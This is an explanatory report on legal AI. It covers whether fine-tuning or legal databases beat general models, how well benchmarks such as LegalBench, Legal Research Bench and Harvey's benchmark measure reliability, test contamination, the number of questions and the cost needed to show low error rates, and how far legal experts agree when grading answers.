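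Thomson Reuters has since compared its new model, connected to its legal databases and a news feed, with five OpenAI and Anthropic models that could search the web. Experts judged the systems in more than 3,000 blind conversations. They preferred the Thomson Reuters system in 54% to 64% of the legal conversations, depending on the rival, and in 43% to 59% of those on general topics. The larger advantage on legal topics is consistent with the databases being largely responsible, but training could also have contributed.

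Legal Research Bench, Vals AI's later test of legal research, gives 91 models the same research tools but doesn't repeat the comparison with legal products. As of 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model, led, meeting every criterion on 55.8% of questions. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original study, scored 43.8% on the same leaderboard. The best score rose by 12 points within months, without different tools or a model built for law. A legal AI company that fine-tuned a model in the spring would have needed a very large gain to stay ahead.

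### Which shortage limits which task

Labels are most likely to be the limiting factor when a task has a short list of possible answers, the document contains everything needed to choose one, and the experts' convention is hard to put into instructions. Coding court decisions and tagging contract clauses both fit this description well. Newer general models have probably weakened the case for fine-tuning on such tasks, but anyone with a few hundred labels can check whether it still helps by training a small model on some of them and testing it against a general model on the rest.

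Access to legal text matters most when the answer depends on a rule that the model doesn't know or that has changed. This is most common with small models, less documented legal systems, and disputes that arose under repealed law.

On harder questions, a model's general ability is often the main limit, even when it has the legal text. With the sections of law the court used in the prompt, the open models in *NitiBench+* reached the court's verdict in only 39% to 79% of their answers, compared with 72% to 92% for the proprietary models. On Legal Research Bench, every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents. The models averaged 20.7% on these questions, compared with 28.4% overall.

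General models also differ widely in how well they perform without sources. In *GPBam* (2026), 32 models wrote full answers to German public law exam problems from memory. Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100, while the best open model scored 44. This large gap reflects differences in both knowledge of German law and skill in applying it, and a few hundred expert answers seem unlikely to close it.

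Tenet's results suggest that expert rubrics can raise a model's general ability on legal work, but the successful examples so far come from companies with large budgets. An advice charity that sorts thousands of similar requests could benefit from labelling a few hundred of them. To answer tenants' questions about eviction, however, it would probably do better to spend the same money on an up-to-date collection of housing law and the strongest general model it can afford.

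## Whether legal benchmarks show how reliable a model is

Legal benchmarks are good for identifying weak models, but they give much weaker evidence that a strong model will rarely make mistakes in a particular area of law. Showing that would require far more expert-checked questions than anyone has written, and many existing questions differ from the ones people need answered.

### How LegalBench came together

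Lawyers' time is expensive, so benchmark builders look for material that already has answers. Some use exams, as Cao and colleagues did with Japan's bar exam. Others reformat datasets that scholars labelled for another purpose, or treat the citations in a judgment as correct search results.

LegalBench relies heavily on reformatted data. Guha and colleagues took its 162 tasks from 36 collections. Some were public datasets, and others were datasets that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released. Contributors wrote the rest for the benchmark after a public call for tasks in August 2022.

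Reformatting a task can make it much easier. The original task in CUAD, the set of labelled contracts, was to find important clauses in long documents. LegalBench turned CUAD into 38 yes-or-no tasks on short excerpts, such as deciding whether a clause lets one party audit the other's records. GPT-4 averaged at least 88% on these tasks in 2023.

The available material also determined what the benchmark covers. Of the 162 tasks, 119 involve interpreting a text and only five involve recalling a legal rule. Contracts and corporate law account for 58 tasks each, while only one task covers the law of evidence. Models answer yes or no in 112 tasks and give open-ended answers in seven. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks lean towards American law, that the documents are short, and that they left out questions on which reasonable lawyers might differ.

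### What a score near 90% means

On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's leaderboard for Guha and colleagues' benchmark with 88.56%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The top 38 models were within 4.5 points of one another. Vals AI calls the benchmark "largely saturated", meaning it barely separates the best models any more.

The top-scoring model agrees with the recorded label on roughly nine in ten questions of this type, averaged over the tasks, but that doesn't mean nine in ten of its answers to clients would be right. The average also doesn't show the large differences between tasks. The best models score about 92% on spotting legal issues and on drawing conclusions, but none exceeds 84% on analysing how a legal argument works.

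The top scores have risen slowly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 86.0%, only 2.5 points below the leader. Wrong or debatable labels may explain some of the gap between the top score and 100%, in which case even a perfect lawyer would not get full marks.

A model's score also depends on how the prompt is written. On some tasks, Guha and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 21 points by replacing technical language in the instructions with plain English. Changing the worked examples in the prompt shifted accuracy by up to 20 points. A charity's clients will phrase their questions in their own way, so the model's accuracy for them could differ a good deal from the published results.

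A high score can also come from an easy test. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a press release in which Paxton AI, a legal software company, announced over 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to tell whether one case had explicitly overruled another, and even programs that only count words do it almost perfectly. The paper also describes a Thomson Reuters research tool that gave false or unsupported statements on 33% of an academic team's questions. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found an error rate of about 10%. Differences between the two sets of questions may well explain the gap, but Thomson Reuters's questions were private, so nobody outside the company could check.

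### Contamination and the tax cases

LegalBench has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on its questions, which could inflate their scores. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from programming, where GPT-4 solved most of the problems a coding contest site had published before the model's training data ended, but failed on later ones.

The most detailed legal evidence concerns SARA, a public 2020 set of 376 questions on US tax law. In 276 questions, a model reads a rule and some facts and decides whether a statement follows. In the other 100, it calculates the tax someone owes. People also wrote the rules and facts in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning, so a computer can work out the correct answers.

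Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, first tested whether models recognised SARA's text. They had a language model reword each case without changing its meaning, and then gave a multiple-choice quiz in which the model being tested had to pick the original wording. Models often prefer certain positions in a list, whatever the options are. To correct for this, the team first ran the quiz with no original among the options, and then put the original in positions that the model tended to avoid. They measured contamination with Cohen's kappa:

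κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the model picks the original, and *p*ₑ is how often it picks the same position when the original isn't there. If a model picks the original 82% of the time, but would pick that position 10% of the time without it, κ is 0.72/0.90, or 80%.

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 90.5% to 92.0% depending on the position. GPT-5.2 scored 67% to 73% at its medium setting, and the older GPT-4o scored 24.5% to 29%. These figures do not measure how much of SARA a model has memorised, because an original written by a person may stand out among machine-made rewordings, and a model can recognise a question without remembering the answer. Still, such large differences between models would be hard to explain without some exposure to the dataset.

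Models with a higher κ also tended to score higher on SARA, but these models were mostly newer and may have been better at tax law. To separate the two explanations, Kordjamshidi and colleagues made a new test set, SARA+. They changed amounts in the facts by up to 30%, figures in the tax rules, or both, and recalculated the answers with the Prolog program. The table shows their results averaged over 12 models.

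| Version of the questions | Yes-or-no questions that need a calculation | The same questions, with Prolog doing the reasoning | Exact tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARA | 93% | 94% | 58% |
| New amounts in the facts | 83% | 95% | 53% |
| New figures in the rules | 83% | 94% | 56% |
| Both changed | 78% | 92% | 50% |

In the first and last columns, the models worked alone. In the middle column, they only translated the facts into Prolog, and a program applied the rules. Accuracy in that column hardly changed, so the new questions were still answerable.

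GPT-5 fell from 98% on the original yes-or-no questions to 73% when both the facts and the rules changed. GPT-4.1, which had a much lower κ than most of the newer models, rose from 80% to 84%. One would expect this if memorisation had inflated the newer models' scores.

The drop probably overstates the inflation. Where the amounts in the facts had changed, the team wrote false statements that were only 1% to 5% away from the correct tax. A model that estimates roughly can misjudge such statements even if it has memorised nothing. On the exact-tax questions, which contain no false statements, accuracy fell by 9 points instead of 15. Rewording cases without changing any numbers barely affected accuracy (89% before, 88% after), so the models were not just matching familiar sentences.

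SARA+ needed little expert time because a program could supply the new answers. But people first had to translate the tax rules into Prolog by hand, and nobody can write a similar program to decide whether an illness excuses a late asylum application. For questions like that, the main defence is to keep the test private, as Drozdov and colleagues do with most of theirs. Keeping a test private doesn't prevent a milder form of the problem, in which a model has seen thousands of very similar questions and needs little reasoning to answer another.

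### From exam questions to legal work

A bar exam is supposed to show whether someone is ready to serve clients. It presumably has some construct validity for human candidates, because people who pass have usually learned skills that carry over to related work. Kapoor and colleagues argue that we can't assume the same of a model, which may recall the right rule in a familiar setting and then fail to apply a recent decision to unusual facts.

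They made their argument in February 2024, when there were few realistic tests to check it against. Lawyers have since helped to build several. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one with 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Practising lawyers supplied real client matters, which the team broke into jobs that a partner might give a junior lawyer. The model gets an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of documents, some irrelevant, and must produce a finished piece of work.

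In one task, a company is buying a fictional software firm for $458 million. The model has to find contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal team and the board. Eight important contracts are mixed in with other papers. The rubric's 57 criteria cover nine legal problems, from the facts of each to the total money at risk, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. Grupen and colleagues reason that a memo that identifies eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, because the missing ones could change the price or emerge after the deal closes.

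Harvey has since enlarged the benchmark, which has 1,749 tasks according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. *Recursa* (2026) describes a newer part that simulates a whole law firm, with 46 fictional clients and 9,288 files. Models have to find which of the firm's past matters are relevant before they can start.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 600 finance and 500 legal tasks from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Legally qualified contributors wrote questions that they would ask a chatbot themselves or that clients had asked them, and the team discouraged exam-style questions. Nearly half of the legal questions (47%) come from the point of view of a non-expert. About 30% of the tasks in both fields involve a conversation of several turns, so the model has to keep track of earlier facts.

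Each PRBench rubric has 10 to 30 criteria and deducts points for harmful or irrelevant content. The best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on the legal tasks and 0.37 on the harder half. Scale AI's *PRBench Legal* lists GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 as the top three on that half, only 0.02 apart. Akyürek and colleagues built the harder half from the questions on which the tested models did worst, which partly explains the low scores there. An answer can also get the law right and still lose points for omitting useful extras, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean a 50% error rate.

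These benchmarks use complete pieces of work instead of LegalBench's short, fixed-answer questions, but they are still selective. Harvey's tasks come mostly from the practice of large law firms. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with official lists of what people do in each occupation. It reports heavy coverage of lawyers' tasks and almost no coverage of the tasks of court clerks or legal secretaries. The map is a rough guide, because Mercor makes benchmarks itself and chose only 29 to include. Its finding is consistent with the concern of Guha and colleagues that benchmarks follow the interests of institutions able to pay for them.

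### Whether the old scores predict the new ones

If short questions measured the ability to do legal work, models that did well on LegalBench should also do well on the newer tests. The table compares five models' scores on LegalBench, on the research test from Drozdov and colleagues, and on a version of the private part of Harvey's benchmark run by Vals AI. The last column comes from *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, as of 19 November 2026.

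| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench | Harvey's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3% | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.0% | 38.9% | 12.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2% | 46.2% | 12.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.8% | 49.0% | 14.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.4% | 47.1% | 18.3% |

Gemini 4 Argon leads all three columns, but the order of the other models changes almost completely. Twenty-seven models with at least 84% on LegalBench also appear on the Legal Research Bench leaderboard, and the correlation between their two scores is about 0.5. LegalBench scores therefore partly predict research ability but leave most of the variation unexplained. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is fourth on LegalBench with 87.4%, but it passed only 20.7% of the research questions. The correlation would probably be higher if the comparison included weak models, because the LegalBench scores here are close together.

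This largely supports Kapoor and colleagues. A charity choosing among leading models would learn little from LegalBench, but it could use it to rule out a very poor model.

Results on the newer benchmarks don't match closely either. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on legal research but is tenth on Harvey's tasks, with 17.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 50.5% of the research questions and 9.2% of Harvey's tasks. Finding the law and drafting from a folder of documents are different skills, so a model can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

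The set-up also affects scores. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026) reported an independent run of the same private tasks, with different tools, one model grader instead of two, and a requirement to use the exact file name. Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2%, and 13 of 28 models passed nothing. In Vals AI's later run, which used corrected tasks, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5.0% and came 37th. The drop suggests that the effect is large, although the two models may also differ.

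### Why pass rates are so low

The scores are low partly because an answer must meet every criterion. In Vals AI's run, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. Harvey's tasks had about 60 criteria each at launch. If a model met each one with probability 0.963, independently of the others, it would complete 0.963⁶⁰ of the tasks, or about 10%. The real figure is higher because missed criteria tend to cluster in the same tasks. If misses were independent, a model would have to meet 99.8% of criteria to complete 90% of tasks.

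A failed task can therefore be anything from a seriously wrong answer to a nearly perfect memo with one wrong date. Drozdov and colleagues found that the 13 models they originally tested failed 73% of the research questions on average, but missed a criterion of the highest weight, the level used for the central legal conclusion, on only 29.5%. Many of the other failures still involved a missing statute or controlling case. Another 4.3% of answers met the whole rubric but cited a web address that was invalid or led to the wrong source.

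For someone deciding whether to appeal, the 29.5% is probably more informative than the 73%. A lawyer who has to file the work needs the stricter measure. Neither leaderboard includes scores for human lawyers, who would surely fail some of these tasks too. LawNext reported that AI products matched or beat lawyers on accuracy in Vals AI's 2025 comparison, which gave partial credit. A low pass rate on the stricter tests is good evidence that someone has to check a model's work, but it can't show that the model is worse than a lawyer.

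### Mistakes in the questions

Legal benchmarks can show how reliable a model is only if their reference answers are right. Butler and Butler reviewed the law questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a general benchmark that cost at least $500,000 to develop, and judged most of them inappropriate, badly framed or mislabelled. In one question, two brothers split a plot of land and record the wrong deeds. The question does not state the jurisdiction, although the rules for transferring land vary by jurisdiction. The reference answer awards both lots to one brother, even though his estate had corrected his deed to cover only one of them.

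They make a similar complaint about AILA, the Indian dataset that counts lawyers' citations as correct search results. AILA is also part of MTEB, a popular benchmark for search models, so its doubtful labels can influence which search model a developer chooses, even for a product unrelated to Indian law.

Butler and Butler built Legal RAG Bench as an alternative. They divided a guide to criminal law and procedure in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages, chose passages at random, and wrote 100 questions that each depend on one of them. The questions avoid the wording of the passage, so a search for matching words won't easily find the passage. Experts wrote a full answer to each question. The team tested every combination of three search models and two language models.

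| Search model | Found the right passage | Answered correctly (average of two language models) |
|---|---|---|
| Isaacus Kanon 2 | 86% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76.5% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 74.0% |

Changing the search model made a large and statistically significant difference to correctness, but changing the language model made almost none (82.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.7% for GPT-5.2). Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval largely determines how well these systems perform. They disclose that their company sells the winning search model and paid for the benchmark, and they have published the data so that others can check the result.

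The conclusion seems right for questions that depend on a single passage, but it is less convincing for legal research in general. On Legal Research Bench, where models often have to combine several sources, pass rates range from 0% to 56% even though all the models use the same search tools.

The table also suggests that the labels are incomplete. With OpenAI's search model, the system found the labelled passage for 52% of questions but answered 76.5% correctly, so at least 24.5% of all its answers were correct without the passage the experts had marked as right. Other passages may have contained the same rule, as Butler and Butler suggest, or the models may have learned it in training.

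When missing one criterion fails a whole task, even rare mistakes in the criteria can lower scores substantially. Vals AI notes that Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy from its private set of 120 tasks, and replaced one source document that didn't match its task. If all tasks have about 60 criteria, 17 is roughly 0.2% of the total. But if the 17 were all in different tasks, no model could have passed those tasks, which make up 14% of the benchmark. Experts might also disagree about the remaining criteria.

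### How many questions would be enough

If a model answers 90% of 250 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/250), or 3.7 percentage points, so its true accuracy on similar questions is plausibly between about 86% and 94%. That is precise enough for many purposes, but if the 250 questions cover all of US law, very few of them test any one problem.

Only 11 of the 208 questions on Drozdov and colleagues' leaderboard concern immigration, and only 22 concern family law. The best models passed six of the immigration questions, which is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Of the eight areas, these two have the fewest questions and the lowest average pass rates.

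Showing that a model almost never fails takes more questions than measuring its average accuracy. A model with a true error rate of *e* has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of answering *n* independent questions without an error. For *n* = 300 and *e* = 1%, this is just under 5%. If a model gets all 300 right, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

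The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users will ask, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the reference answers and the grading are perfect. Real benchmarks don't fully meet any of these assumptions. Errors in law are often related, since a model that misreads a statute in one question is likely to get other questions about it wrong too.

Suppose a developer wants this level of assurance separately for 20 fields of law in each of the 50 states. At 300 questions for each of the 1,000 combinations, the developer would need 300,000 questions. Writing them would cost about $53 million at *LexRubric*'s cost of $177 per question, and would take 1.2 million hours at the four lawyer-hours per question that Drozdov and colleagues report. If changes in the law made 5% of the answers wrong each year, replacing those would cost another $2.7 million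 a year, not including the work of finding them.

A weaker claim needs far fewer questions. The table assumes that the model makes no errors at all.

| What the test would show, at 95% confidence | Questions | Cost at $177 each |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1% in every field in every state | 300,000 | $53 million |
| Error rate below 5% in every field in every state | 59,000 | $10 million |
| Error rate below 1% in every field, averaged over the states | 6,000 | $1.1 million |
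| Error rate below 1%, averaged over everything | 300 | $53,000 |

The cheaper tests pool states or fields of law, so they could miss a serious local problem, such as wrong answers about evictions in Ohio. Pooling all fields looks particularly risky because average pass rates on Legal Research Bench range from 15.9% in family law to 48.8% in health law.

Pooling across states is easier to defend where federal law governs, as with immigration, or where state laws closely match. Nearly every state has adopted the same model statute on equipment leases, the subject of one of Drozdov and colleagues' public sample questions. If five of the 20 fields were purely federal, the number of questions needed would fall from 300,000 to 226,500. Statisticians can also estimate how much accuracy varies between states and use results from other states to refine each state's estimate. With 30 questions per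 combination of state and field, this would take 30,000 questions and cost about $5 million. It would work well if the states were similar, but it could easily miss one state with an unusual rule.

These large numbers are needed only to prove that a model is very reliable. Showing that it isn't costs much less. If a model fails 10% of the questions tenants ask about evictions in Ohio, a random set of 30 of those questions has a 96% chance of including at least one that it fails, and would cost about $5,300. An advice charity could afford that, and would learn more about its clients' risk than from any of the leaderboards.

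## Whether legal experts agree on what a good answer is

A charity that tests a model on 30 eviction questions can trust the result only if different housing lawyers would mark the answers the same way. Lawyers agree well on some narrow questions, such as whether a judgment relies on earlier cases, but much less on how good a long answer is. Spending more money can reduce disagreement caused by mistakes or vague instructions, but not disagreement caused by unsettled law.

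### Why experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. A tired annotator might read only the general rule on appeals and accept "30 days" as the deadline in a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The annotator would presumably correct the mistake once someone pointed out the exception for federal agencies, so paying for a second reader helps.

Experts can disagree because their instructions are vague, even when none of them makes a mistake. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. One answer reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but didn't cite the section with the decisive exception. One examiner gave it 1 out of 10, and the others gave it 7 and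 8. The official grading rules allow 0 to 1 for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which range applies when the decisive section is missing. Adding a sentence about this case to the rules would probably resolve the disagreement.

Clearer instructions do not help when the law is unsettled. Suppose a statute requires landlords to return deposits "promptly". One appeals court has accepted a delay of 45 days, another of equal rank has rejected it, and no higher court has ruled. Careful lawyers with perfect instructions could still disagree about whether a tenant who waited 45 days should win, and asking more lawyers would not establish a single correct answer.

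A dataset that records only the labels doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Lawyers faced this problem before language models. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, asked whether human error or difference of opinion explains why reviewers disagree about which documents a party must hand over in a lawsuit.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way, but some of those matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

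In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legal experts read 1,015 passages from French judgments, each paired with an article of the Civil Code. They decided whether the court had applied the article without naming it.

| | Expert B: yes | Expert B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: yes | 425 | 83 |
| Expert A: no | 256 | 251 |

Experts A and B agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6%. Expert A said yes to 50.0% of the pairs and Expert B to 67.1%. If they had answered independently at those rates, both would have said yes to 33.6% and no to 16.4%, so they would have agreed on 50.0% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

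Kappa also depends heavily on which cases the annotators see. The cases here were difficult because the team had kept only pairs that a strong model classified as matches. The same experts labelled 100 pairs that the model had rejected, and they agreed on 98. Yet kappa for those pairs is 0, because one expert said no to all 100 and the other to 98, so the agreement expected by chance is also 98%. A low kappa can therefore come from easy cases that nearly all have the same answer, as well as from real disagreement.

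Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators and for numerical scores. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80, and treat 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions. Alpha for the 15 Thai answers was 0.36. It was 0.75 for the ten answers to two of the questions, but −0.34, worse than chance, for the five answers to the question about the director. One gap in the grading rules caused most of the disagreement, although 15 answers are too few for a precise estimate.

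### How much lawyers agree on different tasks

Several other teams have measured agreement on legal work:

- For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), trained law students labelled the types of argument in 272 decisions of the two highest Czech courts below the Constitutional Court.
- For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged whether each technical document complied with the EU's AI Act.
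- For *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), experts scored translations of Swiss laws and headnotes.
- For *LEXam* (2025), three experts scored 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10.
- For Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, two specialists marked the facts that supported their predictions of rulings by the European Court of Human Rights.
- For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators decided how well a simplified text kept its legal meaning.

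| What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether a Czech court argued from case law | Alpha 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Compliance with the AI Act | Alpha 0.65 |
| Translations of Swiss laws | Alpha 0.56 |
| Answers to law exam questions | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Translations of Swiss headnotes | Alpha 0.41 |
| Which facts support a human rights ruling | Kappa 0.24 |
| Whether a Czech court argued from practical consequences | Alpha 0.20 to 0.21 |
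| Whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning | Alpha 0.10 |

The figures vary widely, though they are only roughly comparable because the teams used different scales and mixes of cases. Lawyers can usually see whether a court cites a precedent, but it takes interpretation to decide whether the consequences of a ruling influenced the court.

The Czech project shows that spending more on annotation achieves little when the legal concepts are contested. The team put over 1,000 hours into training and annotation, and tried better definitions, more examples, flowcharts and merged categories, but these brought only modest improvements for the three types of argument with the most disagreement. The team thought most of the disagreements were reasonable and attributed them to the legal concepts, which textbooks define more neatly than judges use them. The annotators were students, and more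 experienced ones might have agreed more, but the students did very well on case law, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreements.

Xu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They traced most of their specialists' disagreement to missing context, which a better task description could supply. For example, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights has several parts, and the specialists weren't told which part the applicant relied on.

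Legal experts also seem to agree fairly well on whether a source supports a statement, the check that the 30-day answer fails. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts all gave the same answer for six of the seven citations (86%) in one group of deliberately altered citations. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, lists a kappa of 0.64 between attorneys who applied the yes-or-no criteria in Drozdov and colleagues' research test. That is good but not perfect agreement, and it covers only whether an answer meets a criterion. Attorneys might differ more about which criteria to include.

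### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Perhaps lawyers can recognize good work but can't easily score it with points. Comparative judgment avoids points by having the grader choose the better of two answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubric scoring. The team came from Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI, and Harvey, which supplied 30 commercial legal tasks and their rubrics from its private BigLaw Bench.

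Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. The team generated 50 versions of each answer at each level. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, graded them. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, but never did both. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

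| Measure | Comparative judgment | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the intended answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

To compute the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels. A task scores 1 if this ranking matches the intended order and −1 if it is exactly reversed, and random rankings average 0. The rankings from comparative judgment matched the intended order almost perfectly, while those from the rubrics were barely better than chance.

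The second row shows a much smaller gap. It measures how often a single lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it more points, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 50%.

Pooling the lawyers' judgments explains most of the difference between the two measures. Each pair of levels in a task received between 11 and 23 comparisons. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each has a 66.9% chance of favouring the intended answer, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will favour it only about 64% of the time. The pooled figure is relevant to a company that can hire a panel, but the 66.9% is more relevant to a firm that asks one partner to choose between two memos.

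These results also don't show that lawyers agree with one another. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. They usually saw different versions of the answers, which may explain some of the disagreement. When several lawyers scored the same answer with a rubric, their agreement was moderate, at 0.44.

### What the lawyers were responding to

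The study measured how well lawyers recovered a ranking that the team had created by prompting one model, not whether the answers were legally correct. If an "excellent" answer gave the wrong deadline, a lawyer who noticed and preferred a plainer but correct answer would be marked wrong.

Length complicates the results even more. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and a grader who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues took 300 comparisons, replaced the weaker answer in each with a new version longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat them. The excellent answer won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%.

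A simple model separates the part of the lawyers' preference that goes with length, *L*, from the rest, *Q*:

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 before the swap, and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437 after it

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. At equal length, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. These two figures come from different comparisons, and longer answers may also earn more rubric points. Preferring length isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may cover more risks, but the headline result is much less impressive once length is taken into account.

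Lawyers with four to seven years in practice favoured the intended answer in 74.3% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The most senior group had only seven people, but if the pattern is real, the intended ranking may not match what the most experienced lawyers value.

The result also depends on the rubrics that Harvey supplied, which have between 2 and 26 criteria each. The shortest is for a question about which form a company must file when a shareholder vote is contested. If all three answers name the right form, they should earn the same points for it, however much their analysis differs. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the two answers did earn the same points. Nagl objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. He adds that real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are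 designed to detect those differences, but in this study all six qualities increased or decreased together.

### The case for keeping rubrics

Comparing two answers always produces a winner, even if both are wrong. If two models both tell the user who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs that the deadline is 30 days, a lawyer might choose the clearer answer, and the record would not show that both are dangerous. Under a rubric with a criterion for the 60-day period, both answers would lose points, and the failed criterion would identify the error.

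Rubrics also help developers find patterns in a model's errors. *LexRubric* sorts its 12,337 criteria into six groups, including 3,947 criteria on legal accuracy and 1,505 on completeness. This lets a developer tell whether a model misstates the law or leaves things out, and these problems need different fixes. Developers can also reuse the criteria on later models, perhaps with a model as the grader, whereas they would need new comparisons for each new model's answers.

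Nagl's main argument is that outsiders can audit a rubric. They can check the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. A preference alone doesn't explain the result to a candidate, and a ranking can change when other answers are added to the comparison. This matters for legal advice as much as for exams, because an advice charity needs to know how often a model gets deadlines wrong, not only that it does better than another model.

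Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers could still use a rubric as a guide while comparing answers. It would be sensible to use rubrics to check which answers are safe to rely on, and comparisons to choose between those answers.

### Recording more than one acceptable answer

Nagl explains that when a question has several defensible answers, German examination law forbids examiners from marking any of them wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. He therefore wants rubrics to give credit for the steps of an argument and to set out separate paths for alternative solutions.

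Scoring can be difficult when one question depends on the answer to another. Suppose question A carries four points and question B six, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no never reaches B. Marking that candidate out of ten limits them to four points, but marking them out of four could give them full marks for much less work. The examiner has to choose a rule for such cases in advance.

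Taranukhin and Shwartz, who proposed the "unsettled" label, also suggest listing every acceptable authority for a question. They want benchmark builders to report agreement separately for each kind of label, since experts may agree that a source exists but disagree about whether it supports an inference. A model could still argue for a change in the law if it presented this as an argument and disclosed the authority against it. The "unsettled" label needs a safeguard, such as requiring annotators to cite the conflicting sources, because they could otherwise use it to avoid hard questions.

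Another option is to keep everyone's labels. The Czech team had a senior arbiter choose a final label for each dispute, but also published all the original labels. In Floro and colleagues' study, a third expert settled the 339 disputed French pairs, labelling 314 of them "no". Two-thirds of the best system's false positives were on disputed pairs, somewhat more than the 56% expected if the errors were spread evenly over all the "no" pairs. Readers who had only the final labels could not tell these arguable errors from the clear ones.

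Developers can also train models on the disagreement. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by what a model could represent, including who gave each label. A model trained this way might learn to predict that lawyers would disagree on a question. That prediction would be more useful to a tenant than a confident answer that half of the lawyers would reject.

### What more money can buy

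Hiring more graders works well against individual inconsistency. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. On a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent, one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* graders, where *r* is the reliability of one:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

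With *r* = 0.58, the reliability of the combined score is 0.81 with three graders and 0.87 with five. Adding a second and third grader therefore improves reliability far more than adding a sixteenth and seventeenth.

Averaging experts' scores does not help when they disagree for a reason, such as different readings of the rules. The three Thai examiners' scores for the disputed answer average 5.3, which none of them gave and which fits neither reading. Adding examiners would make the average more precise without resolving the disagreement.

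Money can be better spent on clearer grading instructions than on more labels, because instructions only have to be written once and then improve every later grade. On one German mock exam in Nagl's review, graders' marks for the same script spanned 5.25 points on the 18-point scale without a points scheme and 2.94 points with one.

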